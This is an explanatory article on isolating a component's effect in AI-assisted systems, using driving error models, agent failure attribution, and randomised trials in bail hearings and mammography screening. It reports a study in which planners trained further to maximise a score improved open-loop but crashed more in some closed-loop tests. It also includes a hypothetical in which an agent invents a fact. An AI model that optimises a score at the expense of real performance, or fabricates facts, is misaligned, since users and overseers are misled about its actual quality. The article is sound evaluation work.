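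There is still good reason to expect people and models to work better together in some jobs, because people often have information that the model lacks. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of software that uses health data to predict which resources an emergency patient will need. The staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help, while the software is better at keeping track of resources. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't test whether such teams perform better. The heart-sound experiment couldn't test this either, because its participants had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording.

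## How can one component's contribution be isolated?

The heart-sound study could separate the AI's effect from the doctors' because it had results for the AI alone, for unaided people, and for the two together. Engineers need the same kind of comparison to measure a component's contribution, which is the difference it makes to decision quality in a stated system. They first have to state the baseline (what replaces the component in the comparison) and the versions of the other components, because both choices can greatly change the result.

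### A detector that adds 2 hazards or 26

Suppose a company has an old and a new version of both the detector and the tracker in its landing aid. It tests all four combinations on the same hazardous landings, with these invented results:

| Hazards caught per 100 | Old tracker | New tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 60 | 64 |
| New detector | 62 | 90 |

The new detector also reports distant trucks, but with low confidence scores. The old tracker discards most of these weak detections, so the new detector adds only 2 (62 − 60). The new tracker accumulates them over many images, so with it the new detector adds 26 (90 − 64). Similarly, the new tracker adds 4 with the old detector and 28 with the new one.

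The two upgrades together catch 30 more hazards, but neither way of measuring their individual contributions gives figures that add up to 30. The gains from installing each one alone add up to 2 + 4 = 6, while the losses from removing each one from the finished system add up to 26 + 28 = 54.

The Shapley value does add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. It is the average of a component's contribution over every order in which engineers could install the components. If the detector comes first, it adds 2 and the tracker then adds 28. If the tracker comes first, it adds 4 and the detector then adds 26. The detector's Shapley value is therefore (2 + 26) / 2 = 14, the tracker's is (28 + 4) / 2 = 16, and the sum is 30. For *n* components, the value of component *i* is:

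*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of other components, and *v*(*S*) is the decision quality when engineers have upgraded only the components in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which only those components come before *i*.

The company should choose its figure according to the decision it has to make:

| Practical question | Hazards per 100 |
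|---|---|
| Should we install the new detector and keep the old tracker? | 2 |
| The new tracker is already in service. What do we gain by adding the new detector, or lose by withdrawing it later? | 26 |
| Are the two upgrades together worth their price? | 30 |
| How should we divide the credit between the detector team and the tracker team? | 14 and 16 |

The new detector doesn't add 14 hazards in any version of this system, so the Shapley value is a poor guide to whether to install it. Calculating the value exactly also requires many tests. Kästner and colleagues mention that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, combines 18 learned models. Testing every combination of old and new versions of these models would mean testing 2¹⁸ = 262,144 systems, so in practice engineers would estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

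A gain of 2 per 100 is also hard to distinguish from luck. If, out of 100 hazards, the new detector catches 5 that the old one missed and misses 3 that the old one caught, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 hazards and counts of 50 and 30, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 per 100, which only narrowly excludes zero.

### Removing or replacing a component

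An ablation is a test that removes a component or swaps it for a simpler one. Engineers first fix the metric, the test cases and the versions of everything else. They then choose a baseline, which might be an older model, a simple rule or nothing, and run the system on those cases both with the component and with the baseline. If chance affects the software or the simulator, they repeat each run.

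Removing a component takes care because the rest of the system still needs an input. If engineers replace the runway detector's output with an empty list, the tracker will treat every runway as clear, and the test will measure the harm done by a false all-clear. Engineers also have to decide whether to retune the other components. A test without retuning shows what would happen if the component failed or someone switched it off in the current system, while retuning shows how good a system designed without it could be.

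*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation with the same pattern as the landing-aid example. The program it tests searches the logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents for the mistake that caused the failure. One branch follows errors from step to step, and the other looks for agents stuck in a loop. On 126 failures, the full program found the right step 50.0% of the time, compared with 13.5% without the first branch and 33.3% without the second. The two losses add up to 53.2 points, more than the full program's accuracy. Removing a branch also halved the maximum number of candidates the program considered, from four to two, which may explain part of each loss. On a different set of 58 failures, removing the loop branch lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, or about one failure.

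The losses from removing different parts can also overlap. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar program complete records of 220 failed runs and then withheld parts of them. The program correctly identified 30% of steps with the complete records, 23% without the description of the system, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without either. Withholding both lowered the result by 13 percentage points, less than the 18 points the two separate losses add up to, presumably because each kind of information partly makes up for the lack of the other.

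If a camera and a radar detect exactly the same vehicles, removing either one alone changes nothing, so two separate ablations will make both look worthless. Engineers have to remove them together to find out what the pair contributes.

### Substituting perfect outputs

Ablation measures what a component currently adds. To estimate how much a better one could add, engineers can replace its output with the correct values. For example, they can feed the true positions of vehicles to the real tracker, run the rest of the system as usual and compare the results with those of the existing system. A simulator already stores these positions, but for recorded landings people have to label the images.

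Suppose the old tracker catches 66 of the 100 hazards when it receives perfect detections. It catches 62 with the new detector, so improving the detector further could add at most 4. The tracker misses the other 34 even with perfect detections, so the company should improve the tracker first.

The result is only a rough upper limit. A downstream component may have adapted to imperfect input, as in the captioning system, where correcting the detector's words made a caption worse. The limit may also be unreachable, because the true positions include trucks that no camera could have detected through fog.

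Perfect inputs also make downstream components seem safer than they are. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*. Their learned planner, when given perfect inputs, collided in only 58% of the scenes where it collided when given real perception outputs. The figure was only 32% for a simpler planner that follows the car ahead.

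### Injecting realistic errors

Instead of perfect outputs, engineers can give the downstream component deliberately flawed ones. They do this with an error model, a program that takes the true scene and returns the scene as the real perception software might report it. *CoPEM*, a 2022 paper on such models, describes versions that drop or displace objects with probabilities that depend on the conditions. The method has four steps:

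1. Run the real detector on recordings with known contents, and store each true scene alongside the detector's report.
2. Fit a model that predicts the detector's errors from the scene.
3. In a simulator, pass each true scene through the error model and give the result to the real planner.
4. Compare the planner's decisions with and without the errors, or with one type of error at a time.

Wong and colleagues, who worked at Uber's self-driving division and two universities, tested how realistic the simulated errors have to be. They ran a real perception system on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes and stored the paths the planners chose, then gave the planners five kinds of simulated perception output for the same scenes. The table shows the results for the learned planner. The last column is the number of scenes with a collision under both real and simulated perception, divided by the number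 with a collision under either.

| Simulated perception | Distance from the real plan after 3 seconds | Real collision scenes reproduced | Overlap of collision scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.5 cm | 58.2% | 52.9% |
| Simple random noise | 15.9 cm | 92.7% | 34.5% |
| Random noise fitted to real errors | 18.0 cm | 93.6% | 25.2% |
| Errors that depend on each object | 7.0 cm | 63.6% | 57.6% |
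| Errors that depend on the whole scene | 5.6 cm | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Simple random noise reproduced 93% of the real collision scenes, but the overlap implies that it also produced about 170 false ones for every 100 real ones. The plans made with this noise were further from those made under real perception errors than plans made with no noise. An engineer using this test would spend most of the time investigating collisions that real perception errors would not have caused.

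The most realistic model was a neural network that accounted for the map and for objects hiding one another. It produced only about 14 false collision scenes for every 100 real ones, but it missed a quarter of the real ones. The comparison covers three seconds of planned driving, so it can't show how errors build up over a whole journey.

Engineers can also use error models to search for weaknesses. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) used a newer error model to stress-test a planner and produced realistic errors that raised its collision rate by up to 85%. This kind of test shows how much harm errors can do, but the increase in risk on the road also depends on how often they occur.

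### Timing and correlation

Simulated errors have to last as long as real ones. Consider a detector that misses a truck in 10% of images and a tracker that drops a track after four misses in a row. If an error model deletes the truck's box independently in each image, the probability that it does so in four given images in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But glare lasts longer than one image, so after a real miss, the chance of missing the truck in the next image may be 90%. An error model that includes this dependence gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%. Both models reproduce the detector's average miss rate, but the second makes four misses in a row 729 times as likely.

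Simulated position errors also need to change over time as a real detector's errors do. A real detector might place a parked truck 0.3 metres too far left in every image. If the error model instead shifts the truck's detected position by 0.3 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, the truck appears to move at 3 metres per second, and a planner may brake in response to this false movement.

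Different sensors can also make errors at the same time. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added artificial weather to simulated sensor data. In a pedestrian-crossing scenario, snow cut a camera detector's score from 0.883 to 0.072 but left a laser detector's score at 0.621. Fog lowered both scores, to 0.285 for the camera and 0.254 for the laser. An error model that treats the two sensors as independent would underestimate how often both detectors do badly in fog. The unchanged laser score in snow also needs checking against real data, since snowflakes reflect laser light. The tables cover only the detectors, so they don't show what the car would have done.

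### Mutation testing

Engineers can also inject errors to find out whether their test scenarios are demanding enough. In ordinary software, mutation testing means adding small faults to a program and counting how many the tests detect. Each faulty version is called a mutant. Shin proposes mutation testing for driving systems, in which each altered message between components creates a mutant.

Suppose the altered message leaves out the vehicle ahead. Engineers run every scenario with and without this fault and compare the results:

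| Effect of the fault | Shin's term | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking stay the same in every scenario | Equivalent | The system seems to tolerate the fault, so engineers leave it out of the count |
| Steering or braking changes, but safety does not | Weakly killed | Engineers should look for a harder scenario |
| The car breaks a safety rule that it otherwise obeys | Strongly killed | The scenarios cover this fault |

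If 50 mutants are tested and 10 have no effect, 10 are weakly killed and 30 are strongly killed, the scenarios cover 30 of the 40 faults that matter, or 75%. This figure measures the quality of the scenarios, not the detector's contribution or how often the faults occur.

The rule for equivalent mutants has a weakness, because a fault may have no effect only because another sensor makes up for it or the scenarios are too easy. For example, a fault that deletes the vehicle ahead has no effect on an empty road. Shin also points out that driving simulators can give different results for the same scenario, so engineers need repeated runs to separate the effect of a fault from chance.

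### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

Replaying recorded data is the cheapest way to compare two versions of a component. Engineers feed the same sensor recordings to both and compare the outputs with each other or with what a human operator did. The comparison is accurate until the point where one version would have led to a different action from the one recorded. For example, if a new landing aid warns three seconds earlier than the old one, the pilot might go around, but the recording still shows the original landing.

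Replays can also miss the way small errors accumulate. Suppose a car's planner steers 10 centimetres too far right every half second. In a replay, each new image comes from the human driver's car in the middle of the lane, so the measured error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In a closed loop, each error adds to the previous ones. Unless the planner corrects itself, the car will be 2 metres off course after ten seconds, and its camera images may not resemble those the planner was trained on.

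Replay can also make good planners look bad. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that replay often penalises valid alternatives, such as overtaking when the human driver waited. Replay can hide trade-offs too. *WorkIng* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, points out that the recording fixes how far the car gets, so replay can't show whether a planner gains safety by making less progress.

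Some tests combine the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator generates new camera views as the test car moves, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths and don't react to it. If the test car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements measured without feedback hold in a closed loop. They compared planners trained to imitate human drivers with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a planner for a high score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort.

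In the open-loop test, each planner made one four-second plan, and a simulated controller followed it while other traffic replayed its recorded movements. In the closed-loop test, the planner received new simulated images every half second and made a new plan each time. This test used 288 scenes from a set chosen because another planner had failed in them. The researchers ran it with two execution components. One was a tracking controller that steers a simple model of a car along the plan, which can smooth out abrupt movements. The other moved the car exactly to the planned position. The table shows how much the further training changed each planner's score:

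| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, tracking controller | Closed loop, exact execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

All four planners improved in the open-loop test, but three got worse in the closed-loop test with exact execution. For Qwen-Drive, the number of times the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the tracking controller but rose from 26 to 111 with exact execution.

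Feedback was essential to this reversal. When the car had to follow Qwen-Drive's first plan to the end, switching between the two execution components changed the score by only 0.005. In earlier runs with exact execution, 83% of the retrained planner's plans involved slowing down, so a test of single plans would have shown a car about to slow down. But on average, each new plan set a speed 2.2 metres per second higher than the previous plan had set for the same moment.

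Qwen-Drive's further training therefore contributes +0.136 in one system and −0.388 in the other. A Shapley calculation would average these to −0.126, which matches neither result. Neither execution component is a real car, and the other vehicles didn't react, so the study can't show which result is closer to what would happen on a road.

The results of closed-loop simulation also depend on how realistic the simulated images and drivers are. Replay uses real images and is good for finding detection errors, but simulation is necessary when the system's actions change what happens next. Neither can replace a randomised comparison on real cases.

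### Finding the agent that caused a failure

The methods described so far measure a component's average effect. After an accident or a failed task, developers usually want to know which component caused that particular failure. Researchers have studied this question intensively in systems of language-model agents, where a run may contain dozens of steps by several agents. These studies mostly use office work, web research and programming tasks, so their accuracy figures don't transfer directly to safety-critical systems.

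*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Liao and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. This applies the idea of substituting a perfect output to a single step in a single run.

The definition of the decisive step matters when more than one correction would have worked. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, overlooks it at step 5. Liao and colleagues would choose step 3 under their definition. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. Correcting either step would save the run, so choosing between them is partly a decision about responsibility.

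The best step accuracies in the original 2025 study were 25.5% and 8.8% on two sets of failures, according to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Results from 2026 are better, but still wrong about the step at least half of the time:

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 from a hand-built team | Guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% |
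| 58 from a hand-built team | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| 126 from automatically generated teams | Guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| 126 from automatically generated teams | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 220 with complete records | Chen and colleagues, reading the records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| 220 with complete records | Chen and colleagues, also re-running steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

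Chen and colleagues got their figures from tests in which they also gave the program the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1% from reading alone and 27.6% with re-running. Newer models alone don't solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), three models released that year found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases when they read the logs one step at a time.

### Can high attribution scores mislead?

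A program can score well at identifying the decisive step in a failure without analyzing what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif examined customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. A rule that always selected the last step agreed with the labels for the decisive step 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent gives up, no single step makes success impossible, and the labels put the decisive step near the end by convention. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the actions in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

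Tests with artificial errors can also mislead. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads each step of a run without seeing the others. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one system, whereas GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% after reading the whole run. The inserted errors evidently contained telltale wording. In another collection, a similar classifier was right about 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right about 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. A developer who tested only on inserted errors would have chosen the classifier, even though it did much worse on natural ones. The two kinds of error also came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.

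A stronger test is to correct the suspected step and run the rest again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads the failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then another five times with the agent's original action as a placebo:

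repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent failed because of its email to a customer at step 43. Seven models proposed a better email at that step. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email, so these models scored +80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five after the original refund, so that model scored −60.

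The placebo matters because agents behave differently each time. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a model could get credit for this luck. The 13 models' average scores ranged from +32.3 to +51.3 points, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A high score shows that an action rescues the run, but not that the chosen step was the original cause of the failure.

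The method works only if the software restores the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this at 24 points in a test environment whose tools fail at random. The saved states looked identical to the originals, but runs continued from them differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence that decides when a tool fails, and restoring that position removed every difference. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the fault.

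The result also depends on which agent finishes the run, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) explains. A corrected step may be enough for a strong model but not for a weaker one. Developers who plan to replace the model can't predict the new system's success by joining the first half of the old model's log to the second half of the new model's, because that second half started from a different situation. They have to run the new model from the restored state.

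## What can a trial of the whole workflow show?

Hospitals and courts can test an AI's advice with a randomised trial. Chance decides who works with the advice and who works without it, and researchers compare what happens in the two groups. Such a trial covers the whole workflow, including whether people read the advice and what they do with it. Finding out which individual decisions were right is harder, because a decision often changes the outcome that would have settled the question. Developers can sometimes restore a failed software run and try a different action from the same point, but hospitals and courts can't do this with people.

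### Interventions hide outcomes

If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can later check whether the police arrested that person again. If the judge demands bail instead, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Doctors face it when they treat a patient for a suspected infection and the patient stays well, because the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have needed it.

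Researchers can't avoid the problem by leaving these cases out. A judge who releases only the safest suspects will see very few of them rearrested, even if many harmless people have to pay bail.

The problem is milder when someone can check after the intervention whether the hazard was real. After a go-around, airport staff can find out whether a vehicle was on the runway. In the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial, researchers could confirm whether a patient's heart had stopped, whatever the dispatcher had decided. But if a car brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb, nobody can find out whether the pedestrian would have stepped out.

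### Measuring a difference without knowing the totals

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation solves part of this problem. For each case, they consider the baseline outcome, which is what would happen if nobody intervened. Combining it with the decision gives four cells:

| | No harm without intervention | Harm without intervention |
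|---|---|---|
| Human doesn't intervene | Correct release (*a*) | Missed harm (*b*) |
| Human intervenes | False alarm (*c*) | Correct intervention (*d*) |

Researchers can count *a* and *b* because nobody intervened in those cases and the outcome is visible. For the interventions, they know only the total, *c* + *d*.

In the trial, chance decides whether the human sees the AI's advice in a given case. Apart from sampling error, the two groups therefore contain the same share of cases that would turn out harmless without intervention. The advice can't change this share, which depends only on the cases. Writing 1 for the group with advice and 0 for the group without, and counting per 1,000 cases:

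*a₁* + *c₁* = *a₀* + *c₀*, so *c₁* − *c₀* = *a₀* − *a₁*

*b₁* + *d₁* = *b₀* + *d₀*, so *d₁* − *d₀* = *b₀* − *b₁*

Every correct release that disappears has become a false alarm, and every missed harm that disappears has become a correct intervention. An example with invented numbers:

| Per 1,000 cases | Human alone | Human with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct releases | 620 | 600 | −20 |
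| Missed harms | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| All interventions | 300 | 330 | +30 |
| False alarms | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |
| Correct interventions | Unknown | Unknown | +10 |

The total number of errors is unknown, but the AI adds 10 in both extreme cases. If all 300 of the unaided human's interventions were correct, the human made 80 errors alone and 90 with the AI. If all 300 were false alarms, the human made 380 alone and 390 with the AI.

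Whether the AI makes decisions better or worse depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the AI changes the total harm by 20 − 10*k*, counting each false alarm as 1. The total rises by 10 if the two errors are equally bad (*k* = 1), stays the same if *k* = 2, and falls by 30 if *k* = 5.

These differences could also be due to chance. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in missed harms runs from 33 fewer to 13 more. A difference of 10 per 1,000 would need about 5,300 cases per group to be statistically significant.

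The method assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A suspect who hears that a computer rated them high-risk might behave differently, so suspects in such a trial must not know whether the judge saw a rating. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next.

An intervention counts as "correct" here if harm would have followed without it, even if the intervention didn't prevent the harm, as when a suspect pays bail and then commits a crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and note that separating preventable harm from harm that would happen regardless generally requires stronger assumptions. A trial report should therefore also state how much harm occurred in each group.

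### The bail-hearing trial

The researchers applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which lets the suspect go without a deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score the suspect's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local information into a recommendation.

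For each hearing, chance decided with equal probability whether the judge received the assessment. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it:

| Judge's decision and algorithm's recommendation | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
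| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, algorithm signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The judge demanded cash bail about equally often in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%), so the advice seems to have influenced some decisions without making the judge harsher overall.

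With new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the overall error rate, missed cases or unnecessary cash bail. The best rule they found was to show it only for suspects with high scores and a warning about violence, which would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, but the researchers could still put limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the algorithm agree, either both are right or both are wrong. In 195 of the 943 cases where the recommendation was hidden from the judge, the judge accepted a signature bond and the algorithm recommended bail, so the suspect's later behaviour shows which was right. Only the 89 cases in which the judge demanded bail and the algorithm recommended a signature bond remain uncertain.

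Suppose 50 of those 195 suspects committed a new crime (the trial's real figure may differ). The algorithm would then have been wrong and the judge right about 145 of them, and the reverse for the other 50, so the algorithm would have made 95 more errors than the judge. The 89 uncertain cases could raise or lower that difference by at most 89, which puts it between 6 and 184. The researchers' calculation also uses the other group, which can narrow the range.

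Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, while the difference in missed crimes was generally not significant. The judge was clearly the better choice if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reported that the algorithm alone had a significantly higher overall error rate for missed court dates and violent crime. Llama 3, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, was also harsher than the judge.

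The data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. Bail hearings have high stakes, but they differ from engineering settings because the algorithm is a scoring formula with no sensors and nobody has to act within seconds. The algorithm's failure to help the judge is therefore weak evidence about a landing aid, though the statistical method carries over to other yes-or-no decisions.

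### A screening trial with 105,934 women

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far is MASAI, run in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure that used AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

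In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some were already visible on the earlier mammogram. Counting them also reduces the missing-outcome problem, because a woman whom the radiologists wrongly cleared will often have a diagnosis within the two years. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

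| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate under the AI procedure was 0.88 times the rate under the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI procedure passed. But the interval also includes 1, with data compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them. ecancer nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding.

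The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. This was the largest relative difference among the subgroups in the report, and it too could be due to chance.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening. With 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so having fewer interval cancers accounts for only about 2 of the 6.7 percentage points.

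Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal in underlying disease, so some of the 65 additional cancers would probably have been found later without AI. Others might never have caused harm. Because patients are treated once diagnosed, the trial can't show which cancers were which. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, because invasive cancers can spread. Later screening rounds could show whether the control group catches up.

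The AI procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. For a health service short of radiologists, that reduction would be a good result if safety stayed the same, even without a gain in sensitivity.

Trials of this size are possible because breast cancer is fairly common. If a vehicle is on the runway in one landing out of 100,000, a landing-aid trial with as many landings as MASAI had women would include about one such event. Researchers would have to stage the hazards in a flight simulator, where pilots may be more alert than usual.

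### Separating the parts of a bundle

The MASAI trial measured the combined effect of three changes. The AI group differed from the control group in how many radiologists read each examination, how the hospital chose examinations for a second reading, and whether the radiologists saw marks on the images.

The 76 additional cancers found at screening could have more than one explanation. The marks might have helped radiologists find 90 more cancers, while the loss of second readings caused them to miss 14. In that case, a hospital that could afford it should keep two readers and add the marks. Or the triage might also have helped, by making radiologists look harder at high-scoring examinations.

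Two additional groups would separate the marks from the triage:

| | No marks on the images | Marks on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every examination | MASAI's control group | Additional group: marks only |
| AI decides between one and two readers | Additional group: triage only | MASAI's AI group |

With all four groups, researchers could measure the effect of the marks with and without triage, and the effect of triage with and without the marks. A hospital needs the effect under its own procedure rather than a Shapley value. Comparing any two groups as precisely as MASAI did would take about 212,000 women across all four.

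Even this design would not separate the effect of the AI's choice of examinations from the effect of fewer readings. That would take another group in which the same share of women, randomly chosen, got a single reading. An ethics committee might refuse to approve this, because some women would lose a second reader for no medical reason.

A British trial called EDITH will answer some of these questions. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a trial registry, it plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. It has three groups:

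- Two human experts read every mammogram, as now.
- One expert reads the mammogram, and AI replaces the second reader by looking for cancers the expert missed.
- AI reads first, and one or two experts then read the mammogram depending on the risk it found.

EDITH will compare each AI group with standard reading, so it can show whether AI works better than current practice as a second reader, as triage, or both. But it has no group in which two human readers see AI marks. The main analysis will cover cancers detected and women recalled for further tests. Results on interval cancers will come later.

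Another way to isolate the AI's contribution is to hide its results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send an examination to the final discussion by itself. This design shows what the AI detects that two independent radiologists miss, because its marks can't affect how they read.

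Trials of any kind are rare. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three.

### Silent trials

Before a full trial, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model processes data from real patients as they arrive but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery.

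The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but only 0.50, which is chance level, on new patients, and it classified every one of their kidneys as obstructed. The new patients were younger on average, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. An interface contract that specified the file format could have prevented the failure.

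Silent trials can also reveal a badly chosen threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammography model on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites. The researchers had set the model's threshold on data from 2016. In the first weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter threshold lowered the model's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Because the trial was silent, the mistake caused no unnecessary recalls.

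Missing outcomes are especially awkward in a silent trial. If the model flags a woman and the human readers don't, she has no further tests, so a cancer that only the model found counts as a false alarm until it shows up later. The London trial counted only cancers found during the same round of screening. In a separate study of 115,973 older cases with 39 months of follow-up, Kelly and colleagues found that the model had flagged 25% of the interval cancers.

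A silent trial also can't measure how people respond to the advice, which was the weak point in Copenhagen.

### Spillover between cases

Randomising case by case, as in the bail and Copenhagen trials, is efficient because the same people work with and without the advice. But what they learn from one case can affect how they decide the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

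They separate four effects, which an invented example makes clearer. Suppose doctors have these accuracies, depending on their past experience with an AI:

| Past experience | AI shown today | AI not shown today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 80% |
| AI shown in every case for months | 83% | 77% |

- The immediate effect is what happens when doctors see the AI for the first time: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
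- The habituation effect is the change in assisted accuracy as they get used to it: 83 − 86 = −3 points.
- The global effect compares permanent use with no use at all: 83 − 80 = +3 points. It always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is what remains when someone takes the AI away: 77 − 80 = −3 points. A negative value means that the doctors have lost skill.

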